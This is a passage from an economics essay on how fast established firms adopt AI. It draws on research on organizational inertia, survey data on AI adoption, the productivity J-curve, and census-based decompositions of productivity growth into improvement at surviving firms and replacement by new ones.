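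A study's result can therefore depend on how long it follows firms. Suppose a change raises a firm's annual hazard of failure from 5% to 15% for two years, then lowers it to 3.5%. Ten years after the change, 56% of the firms that changed are still open, compared with 61% of those that did not. The firms that changed take about fifteen years to catch up, so a ten-year study would make the change look like a mistake.

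*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) uses the longest records, which cover 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a change, and the extra risk then declined. This fits the theory, in which a change makes an old organization new again for a while. The effects also varied with the type of change and when in the newspaper's life it came.

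But change does not always cause this early harm. By 2002, researchers had found it among US bicycle makers and among women's and minority organizations, but had found the opposite among wineries and American car makers. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode, who compiled these cases in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change* (2002), suspected that a flaw common to all the studies caused the disagreement.

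### Firms that change were already different

Firms do not change at random, so comparing firms that changed with firms that didn't can mislead researchers. They may conclude that renting more space made a firm grow, when the firm rented it because it was already growing, or they may blame a new head for the trouble that led the firm to replace the old one.

Beck and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each firm with itself before and after a change (a fixed-effects model). This removes the influence of every difference between firms that stays constant over time, including unmeasured ones. They applied the method to about 1,400 businesses founded around Munich in 1985 and 1986. In the usual comparison between firms, those that enlarged their premises grew about ten percentage points a year faster than others. Compared with their own earlier growth, the same firms grew slightly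 slower, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Moving, raising more equity and changing legal form also seemed to help in the first comparison but had no clear effect in the second.

Replacing the chief executive was the only one of the five changes that Beck and colleagues had classed as core. The usual comparison showed no effect, but the comparison within firms showed that annual employment growth fell by about eleven percentage points, which supports the inertia theory. The within-firm comparison assumes that a firm's underlying performance stays constant, but a firm that expands after an unusually good year would probably slow down anyway. It also doesn't work for survival, because a firm fails only once and so offers no before and after to compare. Most tests of the inertia theory concern survival and therefore lack this safeguard.

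The same problem affects the claim that change builds momentum. Kelly and Amburgey found that an airline that had made one kind of change was much more likely to make the same kind again, and Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett found that a change made another of the same type more likely for a time. If that is true of AI, the firms that reorganize early will keep reorganizing and get further ahead of the rest. But some firms may be more ready to change than others, and those firms will make more changes both before and after any given date, even if no change causes the next.

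When Beck and colleagues allowed for this, the effect reversed. They examined a German bank's personnel rules, a manufacturer's quality rules, and changes of printer and publication frequency among Viennese newspapers between the world wars. In each case, past changes made further change less likely. They repeated the challenge in *Momentum or deceleration?* (2008), arguing that organizations become less ready to change as their changes accumulate. One reason may be that each revision leaves less to fix.

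However, the correction may go too far. If a rule changed once in twenty years, on a random date, its history would contain one change while the count of past changes was zero and none afterward. The first change would then seem to have prevented a second. The 38 Viennese newspapers that changed their frequency made only 61 such changes in total, so many must have changed just once. The true effect of past change could be positive or negative.

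### Disputed measures and narrow samples

Studies disagree about which changes are core and which are peripheral, so a researcher who chooses the label after seeing the result can make almost any finding fit the theory. Beck and colleagues treated a new chief executive as a core change and found that it slowed growth. Kelly and Amburgey described the same change as peripheral in the Toronto voluntary organizations, where it was associated with a lower failure rate. They also listed a change of structure among the core changes in Toronto, while Singh and Lumsden gave structure as an example of a peripheral feature in the same city's voluntary organizations.

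The organizations studied are often unlike the incumbents that matter most for AI. About 96% of the Munich firms started with fewer than ten people, so replacing the chief executive usually meant replacing the founder of a tiny business. Critics of organizational ecology, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, complained that it studies trivial organizations and ignores giant corporations, which can shape their surroundings. Singh and Lumsden replied that several studies had included large firms, and that more than a hundred companies had dropped out of the Fortune 500 within five years. Most of those companies had merged, shrunk or been bought out. Singh and Lumsden conceded that selection probably matters less for the largest organizations.

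A merger is also not clearly a failure. Kelly and Amburgey counted an airline as failed if another airline absorbed it, even though its planes and crews might have kept flying. They repeated the analysis without the acquired airlines and got the same results. The distinction could matter more in other industries, since an incumbent may sell itself at a good price because its reorganization worked.

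The records support the claim that core changes are infrequent. Over 23 years, the 136 airlines made 89 strategic changes of the four types, or about two for every three airlines. Older health maintenance organizations, a type of US health insurer, took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status after a radical shift in their market. But inertia alone does not determine the outcome. *Industries in Turmoil* followed 487 US newspapers as they adopted hyperlinks between 1997 and 2007, and it emphasizes the role of the newspapers' own choices in their long-term transformation.

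None of these studies measures how many years a firm takes to adopt a better way of working once it is available, so they cannot give a value for the delay *D*(*y*). They do suggest that the delay is likely to be in changes to a firm's core. Older firms may be slower to make such changes, for example handing claims to AI agents, and may run a higher risk of failure for some years afterwards. Researchers have found that extra risk in only a minority of tests, however, and have no reliable figure for its size. There is little evidence that age prevents peripheral changes, such as giving staff a chatbot, or that these changes endanger the firm.

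## How established firms are adopting AI and what it costs them

When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, the share had reached 25.0%, according to Bureau figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Changes in the question account for part of the rise, but the share also rose from 17.3% to 24.6% between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, while the wording stayed the same. If it kept rising at that pace, half of all US businesses with employees would use AI by late 2029.

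### What the Census figures count

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and Tabarrok reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that the jump was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where reported use went from roughly 5% of firms to 12%. A manufacturer that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would count as an AI user under the new question but not the old one. The old question therefore came closer to measuring deployment than the new one, which is closer to measuring adoption in the broad sense.

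The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The national figure fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference. Among health care and social assistance businesses, the figure fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but that sector's estimates had also moved by three points between earlier surveys.

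Businesses have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, that compares these predictions with what businesses reported six months later. Their answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of businesses using AI would rise by more than 25%, but it rose by 14%. By late 2025 the predictions were much closer, with over 20% of businesses expecting to be using AI in six months and about 21% actually doing so.

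### How much of the firm uses it

Most firms that use AI use it in a small part of their work. From November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses a longer set of questions, and about 117,000 replied. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the replies in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. They found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the fifteen functions on the Bureau's list. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users) and strategy and business development (45%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

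Writing and editing were by far the most common uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it helped their workers with tasks but neither replaced any nor created new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

According to Tabarrok, 2.3% of firms reported that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% reported a decrease and 95.7% reported no change. These are probably percentages of firms that use AI, because when the same questions were first asked two years earlier, 5.4% of firms reported a change but only about 5% of businesses used AI. If so, fewer than one US business in 200 had cut jobs because of AI by early 2026.

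Job cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations. After controlling for these differences, Bonney and colleagues found no clear link between job cuts and the number of tasks in which workers used AI. This is consistent with employment depending on how firms reorganize work rather than on how many people have a chatbot. However, the evidence is correlational, and only about 10% of the businesses the Bureau contacted replied.

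Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, they call adoption "widespread but shallow". Generative AI has spread to a great many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly the same job, and presumably the same tools on the market, differ in whether they use AI at all.

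### Why surveys disagree

Published adoption rates for the same country and year can differ by a factor of four or more. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 900. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff work with it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

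In Allen's figures, US firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, and a household survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that, after weighting for firm size, 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI in some form.

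Weighting can't explain the whole gap, because the Census figure is only 32% even when weighted by employment. Allen suggests several other reasons. The person who fills in the Census form may not know what other departments do, and about a tenth of respondents say they don't know. Someone who remembers the old question may think that only substantial use counts. Senior executives may feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI. The Census answers probably miss some use, since the share of workers who use AI cannot be larger than the share who work at firms where somebody uses it.

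In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) gives Ramp's figure as 55.9% and notes that it covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction records. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use, but 36% of them worked at organizations with revenue above a billion dollars.

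| Population | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees (Kent Applied, from Census data) | October 19 to November 1, 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers, generative AI only (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI (Benaich) | September 2026 | 56% |
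| Firms in four countries, according to executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| US workforce at AI-using firms, according to executives (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |

Despite their firms' high adoption rate, about nine in ten of the executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the US expected 2.25%. These effects could be small because organizations are slow or because, as Patel argues, the models could not yet do much more. The answers also date from January 2026 or earlier, before the release of much stronger models later that year.

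### Why large firms lead

Large firms are the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged the Census figures over the six surveys up to October 4, 2026.

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

This does not necessarily contradict the theory of structural inertia, which predicts that organizations become more rigid as they grow, because a large firm has more departments, any of which could lead it to report using AI. If each department independently has a 3% chance of using AI, a firm with one department has a 3% chance of being a user and a firm with twenty has a 46% chance. Allen makes the same point in general terms and adds that AI may matter less to the large firm's business.

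Large firms also have an economic reason to adopt AI first. A system that inspects products for defects by camera costs a lot to set up but very little for each further product, so a manufacturer with ten times the output pays about a tenth as much per unit. Inertia theory also concerns a firm's core features, and a firm doesn't change those when it buys chatbot licences for its marketing staff. A better test of the theory would compare how much firms change after they adopt AI.

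In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly payroll records to compare Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with non-adopters. They measured how far each firm's employment had moved from its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The adopters had hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff, especially in occupations whose tasks AI can do. The effect appeared only in firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

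That is consistent with large firms adopting AI first but changing the least. It doesn't prove this, because large firms may have deployed AI by producing more with the same staff. A firm that had grown unusually fast before 2023 would also tend to fall below its earlier path whether or not it adopted AI. Beck and colleagues' comparison of Munich firms had the same problem.

Firm age fits the inertia theory better than firm size. Yotzov and colleagues found that older firms and firms with older directors used AI less, although larger firms used it more. Since large firms also tend to be old, the effect of age is easy to miss in a table that sorts firms only by size.

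### What ChatGPT records add

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) studies organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that an employer administers for its staff. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Their data record what people did with the product, so they don't depend on what respondents know or remember. The data exclude personal accounts and other companies' products.

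The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that were already customers in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. The total therefore rose by six times its starting amount, and these older customers accounted for about half of that increase. Their share of the growth would not appear in a count of adopters.

Customers' use of the product began growing faster in early 2026, at the same time for those who had bought it two years earlier and those who had bought it three months earlier. If the main limit had been how long organizations take to learn, each group would have sped up at a different time. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the cause was probably something that affected all customers. Better models are an obvious candidate. If they were the cause, part of what looks like slow organizational learning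 in earlier data was firms waiting for AI worth using. However, use here means the amount of text, which is a poor measure of value and can rise without firms reorganizing their departments.

The ways employees used ChatGPT suggest that firms had mostly not changed how they work. Technical writing and documentation, other technical work on computers, and drafting messages made up a large share of use. Employees across departments and ranks used it. Trainees and others early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer than average. The heaviest users were therefore the people with the least authority to change how the firm works.

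Chatterji and colleagues also compared 2024 accounts for US public companies. The median customer had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for non-customers. Companies were more likely to buy the product if they had spent heavily on administration, sales and management, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of organizational know-how. But among buyers, larger companies had fewer active users and less output per employee. This may be partly because a company with 50,000 employees that buys access for only one division will have a low average. The pattern agrees with the Danish finding that adoption by a large firm is weak evidence of change inside it.

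### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing work takes staff time that could have gone into the firm's ordinary business. Nomura and Tatsumi (2026), in *AI Deployment and Productivity*, list what large firms have to do before AI works outside a pilot project: connect it to old software, meet security and data rules, rewrite approval procedures, decide how to handle exceptions and set up human oversight. (Tatsumi works for Accenture, which sells such services.) Much of this work is the cascade that Hannan and colleagues modelled, in which a change in one department forces changes in others.

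The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how these costs affect productivity statistics in a 2021 article, *The Productivity J-Curve*. Company and national accounts record machines and purchased software as investment. They mostly do not record new procedures, retrained workers or cleaned-up files, even though firms give up output to create them and benefit from them for years. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building these assets and too high later, when the assets help produce output but are not counted as an input. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its old level, like a letter J.

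A hypothetical insurer has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of insurance services a year. Ten of them spend two years rebuilding the claims process around AI instead of doing their normal work. After they return to their normal work, all 100 staff produce 15% more than before.

| Year | Staff on normal work | Staff rebuilding claims | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded output per person |
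|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 and later | 100 | 0 | $11.5m | $0 | $115,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10%, but if the new claims process is worth what it cost, the insurer has produced as much as before. In year 3 the recorded gain is too high, because the insurer now owns an unrecorded asset that cost $2 million. If an asset like this has to earn 25% a year to cover its financing and its loss of value, $0.5 million of the $1.5 million gain is an ordinary return on investment. The real improvement in efficiency is then 10%, compared with the recorded 15%.

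Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States. With the hidden investment included, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. Nomura and Tatsumi describe an error in the opposite direction. If the insurer hires consultants to rebuild the claims process and statisticians underestimate how much work the consultants did, recorded inputs are too low and productivity growth looks too high. Productivity figures, whether weak or strong, are therefore not good evidence of how well firms have deployed AI.

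The insurer recovers its lost output 16 months after finishing the new process, or 40 months after starting. That may be too long when AI changes every few months. If a new model makes the process out of date in year 4, the insurer never recovers the cost of reorganizing, and managers who foresee this might reasonably wait. Fast progress in AI can therefore slow its deployment. But the next reorganization may be cheaper, because the insurer can reuse the cleaned-up files and what its staff have learned. Nomura and Tatsumi expect costs to fall as firms gain this experience.

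### Electrification

The usual precedent for a long dip is electric power. The economic historian Paul David used it in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the decade that followed. David found that the growth in electric motors accounted statistically for about half of that acceleration.

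Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the factory ceiling, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it, and factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. At first many owners just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings, and could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

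Forty years is a poor estimate of how long organizations need to reorganize. Power from central stations was expensive until well into the twentieth century, and motors had to improve. Old factories also remained usable, so it often made sense to wait until a building wore out. David observed that fast-growing industries could adopt the new layout sooner because they were building new plants anyway. None of this waiting counts towards the delay *D*(*y*). Firms today can use AI models over their existing internet connections. The precedent supports the claim that a general technology pays off mainly after people rearrange work around it, but it can't be used to estimate how many years that will take for AI.

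### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside individual firms. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturing plants and firms about AI, and combined the answers with production records. By 2021 about 23% of plants used at least some AI, for example to inspect products by camera, predict when a machine would break down or forecast sales. Companies could not yet buy agents built on language models.

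Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. AI use was measured with an index that combined each plant's answers. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the typical difference between plants, was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour, capital and materials combined. The comparison adjusts for many other differences between plants, but plants that expect AI to suit them are more likely to adopt it, which would hide some of the losses AI causes at other plants.

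To deal with this, McElheran and colleagues also used an instrumental variable, something that changes whether a plant adopts AI without otherwise affecting its productivity. They used whether a shortage of AI skills had held the plant back. The estimated loss then rose to roughly 44%, but this figure applies only to plants whose decision depended on those skills. For example, out of 100 plants, 20 might adopt AI in any case, 70 might not adopt it in any case, and 10 might adopt it only if they had enough people who understood it. The method measures the loss for those 10. AI probably suits these marginal adopters less well than the first 20, which may include digitally advanced plants that gain from the start. The researchers say the figure does not represent such plants. It also depends on the assumption that a shortage of AI skills affects a plant's productivity only by changing whether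 it adopts AI, which is hard to verify.

At least some of the loss was real rather than a result of unrecorded investment. Plants with more AI held more half-finished goods, as they would if production were running less smoothly. They also bought more industrial robots and shed workers. AI can cause losses in several ways. For example, a system that adjusts a production line by trial and error will waste output on bad settings, and a cautious manager might keep the old line running as a backup.

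Older plants suffered most of the loss. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had served them well, and young plants have fewer such practices to lose. The researchers describe a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards, which engineers and managers then used to find the causes. They suggest that AI can interfere with such a system, which depends on people's habits. A plant that loses its old source of knowledge before the new one is reliable is worse off for a time, much as Hannan and Freeman expected of an organization that changes its core.

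The later results were better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. In firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These gains apply to firms that survived. The data don't record exactly when a plant adopted AI, so the study cannot show when the losses end.

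The extra loss at old plants compared with young ones is a better measure of inertia than the average loss, because young plants also have to install AI and learn where it fails. It is uncertain how far this result applies to AI agents in offices. The loss could be smaller there, because the parts of a factory depend closely on one another and an agent that accepts instructions in plain language may need less preparation than a forecasting system did in 2021. But an agent can also take over more of the work, which leaves more procedures to rewrite.

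### Finding out where AI helps

Even a firm with no old structure has to discover what to do with AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested how much this matters in *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment on 515 fast-growing startups. The "mapping problem" is their term for the difficulty of finding where in its production process a firm can gain from AI, and how.

*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes an experiment in which all the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. The researchers randomly assigned some startups to study cases of AI-native companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general business practice. Any later difference between the groups should therefore come from the examples rather than from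 better tools or more skill. One startup replaced the usual sequence of dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and debt collector with a chain of AI modules.

Startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, but their demand for labour did not change.

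The revenue result is probably a poor guide to a typical firm's gains, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose 90 of 100 startups earn nothing and ten earn $10,000 each. If the examples raise those ten to $19,000 and do nothing for the other 90, average revenue is 1.9 times as high. The amounts could also be small. One success in the study went from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers, during the ten-week programme. A startup that needs less capital for a few weeks also may not need less to build a large company.

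Even so, the experiment separates ignorance of AI's uses from organizational rigidity better than any study of old firms could. The companies were young, already had the tools and had no established structures to dismantle, yet many still overlooked profitable uses until someone showed them examples. An old insurer has the same problem in addition to its departments, rules and habits, so only part of its delay comes from being old.

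Firms' lack of knowledge may be easier to fix than their need for internal approval. Once one insurer has shown how to settle claims with AI agents, its competitors can easily learn from the case study. The startups could act on what they learned within weeks, but an insurer that reads the same case study still needs its finance and audit departments to agree.

### Whether AI makes reorganizing cheaper

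AI might also do some of the reorganizing. Old software helps make large firms slow to change, because replacing it used to take years and often failed. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Translating the project's roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days with one engineer in charge.

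GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by Engineer's Codex in November 2026, one engineer did most of the work with support from a team. The AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

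These savings are large and bear directly on the cost of connecting AI to old systems. But a rewrite has a clear goal, which is to do what the old program did, and engineers can run both and compare the results. Reorganizing a claims department is meant to change what people do, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. Both projects also belonged to software companies, whose engineers knew the code and were used to AI, while a bank's forty-year-old payment system may have rules that nobody wrote down.

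The cascade model helps to estimate how much time firms could save if AI sped up technical work. In the most entangled of the three insurers described earlier, a change in claims led to an expected 7.5 months of reorganizing elsewhere, at six months for each department. If half of that time is programming and moving data, and the rest is negotiation, approval and training, then reducing the technical half to nothing would cut the total to 3.75 months. Any further reduction would require faster negotiation, approval or training.

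AI can help a little with the organizational changes that adoption requires. It can draft the new approval limits and search old manuals for forgotten rules, which would help the people who start a change understand the organization. It cannot settle which department gives up staff and budget, because the department heads disagree about who should lose, not about the facts. Faster programming also doesn't resolve who is responsible when an AI agent wrongly refuses a claim. Finance and audit may want months of experience with the agents before they accept a new assignment of responsibility, even if the software was ready in a week.

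## How much economic change comes from firms being replaced

The slowness of established firms matters less if most economic growth comes from selection, in which better firms take business from worse ones. Economists have estimated selection's share of growth by following individual shops, factories and firms through decades of census records.

### Splitting productivity growth into parts

An industry's labour productivity is its output per hour of work. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2002), in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, treated it as the average productivity of separate places of business, such as shops, each weighted by its share of the industry's hours. Let *p*<sub>e</sub> be the productivity of shop *e*, *s*<sub>e</sub> its share of hours and *P* the industry average, with 0 and 1 marking the start and end of the period. *C* is the set of shops that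 continue throughout, *N* the new ones and *X* those that close. Growth in the industry's productivity is then

Δ*P* = Σ<sub>C</sub> *s*<sub>e0</sub> Δ*p*<sub>e</sub> + Σ<sub>C</sub> (*p*<sub>e0</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) Δ*s*<sub>e</sub> + Σ<sub>C</sub> Δ*p*<sub>e</sub> Δ*s*<sub>e</sub> + Σ<sub>N</sub> *s*<sub>e1</sub> (*p*<sub>e1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) − Σ<sub>X</sub> *s*<sub>e0</sub> (*p*<sub>e0</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>).

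Suppose a town has three shops, A, B and C. Ten years later, C has closed and a new shop, D, has opened.

| Shop | Share of hours, year 0 | Sales per hour, year 0 | Share of hours, year 10 | Sales per hour, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $100 | 40% | $110 |
| B | 30% | $120 | 40% | $120 |
| C | 20% | $70 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 20% | $130 |

Average sales per hour rise from $100 to $118. The formula divides the $18 as follows, in the order of its five sums.

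| Part of growth | What it measures | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within | Improvement at surviving shops, weighted by their old shares | A: 0.5 × $10 = $5 |
| Between | Share gained by surviving shops that started above the average | B: 0.1 × $20 = $2 |
| Cross | Whether the shops that improved also gained share | A: −0.1 × $10 = −$1 |
| Entry | New shops' advantage over the starting average | D: 0.2 × $30 = $6 |
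| Exit | Closed shops' shortfall from the starting average | C: 0.2 × $30 = $6 |

Net entry is the sum of entry and exit, or $12 of the $18. It is the part of growth that comes from new shops being more productive than the shops that closed. The formula doesn't depend on who owns the shops, so if one company owned both C and D, net entry would still be two-thirds of the growth, even though no new firm had appeared.

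### Shops

Foster and colleagues applied the formula to about 1.5 million US retail establishments with close to 20 million workers. Between 1987 and 1997, the sector's sales per hour rose by about 11%, and net entry accounted for 98% of the rise. Surviving shops as a group contributed almost nothing. Their own improvement accounted for 16% of the rise, and shifts of share towards the better shops accounted for 24%, but a cross term of −39% cancelled nearly all of this because the shops that improved tended to cut staff.

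Shops opened and closed at a very high rate. Among the least productive fifth of shops in 1987, weighted by hours, 70% had closed by 1997, compared with 39% of the most productive fifth. The job figures imply that shops less than ten years old provided about 54% of retail employment in 1997.

Many of these new shops belonged to chains that already existed. The table compares productivity with that of surviving shops in 1987.

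| Group of shops | Productivity (surviving shops in 1987 = 100) |
|---|---|
| New shops of existing firms | 111 |
| New shops of new firms | 93 |
| Closed shops of surviving firms | 89 |
| Closed shops of firms that disappeared | 75 |

Existing firms' new shops accounted for 37% of productivity growth over the decade and new firms' shops for 17%, even though new firms created more of the jobs. Over five-year periods, new firms' shops lowered average productivity. Many were weak and soon failed, in line with the liability of newness, and the survivors barely improved after opening. Existing firms' new shops started out more productive and kept improving.

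An incumbent can therefore bring better methods into its industry without reforming its existing operations. An old insurer might leave its claims department as it is, open a subsidiary in which AI agents settle claims, and move its customers there. Its speed would then depend on how fast it could build the new business rather than reform the old one. Baring Brothers gained the same advantage from its separate securities business.

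But the retail evidence only partly supports this. Walmart could grow by repeating a format that already worked, while an old insurer would have to invent one for AI. The chains also mostly displaced other firms' shops and did little to replace their own weak ones, since closures by surviving firms contributed only 3% of the growth, compared with 42% from closures by firms that disappeared.

The pattern also varied within retail. In department stores, improvement at surviving shops and net entry each accounted for more than half of growth, while the other terms were negative. Among warehouse clubs and similar general stores, surviving shops got worse and net entry accounted for 142% of growth. New firms contributed most in catalogue and mail-order selling, which included early internet shops. A new way of reaching customers may have given them an opportunity they lacked in industries where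 success depended on having many large stores.

*Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to 2017. Under its newer classification of industries, net entry accounts for 80% of the growth in the first decade instead of 98%.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Due to surviving shops | Due to new shops | Due to closures |
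|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1997 | 1.8% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 1997–2007 | 3.0% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| 2007–2017 | 1.2% | 43% | 18% | 39% |

Replacement dominated retail growth while the more productive national chains were expanding, but by the last decade the contribution of new shops had shrunk to less than a fifth. Shops opened by entirely new firms contributed about 10% of growth in the first decade and 4% in the second, and in the third they lowered the average. Smith and colleagues suggest that once the chains had spread across the country, they improved the shops they already had. The productivity of the chains' surviving shops rose by 26% between 1997 and 2007.

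Sales per hour are an imperfect measure of productivity. A warehouse club that leaves customers to find and carry their own goods sells more per hour partly because it provides less service.

### Factories

Replacement was less important in manufacturing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found that net entry accounted for 29% of the growth in output per hour at US factories between 1977 and 1987, while improvement within surviving factories accounted for 77%. (These add up to more than 100% because the remaining terms were slightly negative.) Under other measures of productivity, net entry's share was between 25% and 31%.

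The steel industry shows how much old plants can sometimes change, although it took an industrial crisis to make them do so. During those ten years, much of the industry's production moved from huge integrated mills to smaller mini-mills, and many plants opened or closed. Yet 93% of the growth in output per hour came from within surviving plants, which retooled and shed workers. The average steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 employees in 1980 and at one with 4,000 by 1985.

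The share of productivity growth that came from replacement was between the US retail and US manufacturing shares in British factories. *Restructuring and Productivity Growth in UK Manufacturing* (Disney, Haskel and Heden, 2000) covers 1980 to 1992, when output per hour grew by 4.5% a year. About half of this growth came from plants opening, closing, and gaining or losing share, and nearly all of that half came from new plants replacing those that closed. The other half came from within surviving plants, mostly because they cut staff and used more machinery per worker. On a measure that also counts capital and materials as inputs, improvement within surviving plants made up only 5% of growth.

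Disney and colleagues also distinguished stand-alone plants from those that belonged to a larger group. Stand-alone plants that survived the twelve years had almost no productivity growth. Groups closing poor plants and opening better ones accounted for about a third of productivity growth in all manufacturing, twice as much as the entry and exit of stand-alone plants. This is better evidence that large companies renew themselves by replacing their units than the retail figures are.

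### How the method affects the result

These percentages depend partly on the formula used to calculate them. When Disney and his co-authors applied an older formula to the same British data, net entry's share fell from 49% to 14%. The older formula does not compare plants with the industry average, so entry looked unimportant simply because the new plants were smaller as a group than the plants that had closed.

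The measured contribution of entry and exit also depends on which average is used for comparison. Foster's formula compares a new shop with the industry's average at the start of the period, so it credits the new shop with progress that every shop has made since. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, the economists Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec compare entrants with the surviving firms of the same year. In the invented town, surviving shops sell $115 per hour in year 10, so D's contribution falls from $6 to $3. C is compared with the surviving shops' year 0 average of $107.50, so its closure counts for $7.50 instead of $6. Net entry is then $10.50 of the $18. For Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, Melitz and Polanec found that older methods misjudged the contribution of entry and exit by up to ten percentage points of productivity growth.

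Foster and colleagues found that net entry contributes more over longer periods, because weak newcomers have had time to fail and strong ones to improve. If AI changes an industry within two or three years, new firms will have much less time to displace old ones than they had in the ten-year studies.

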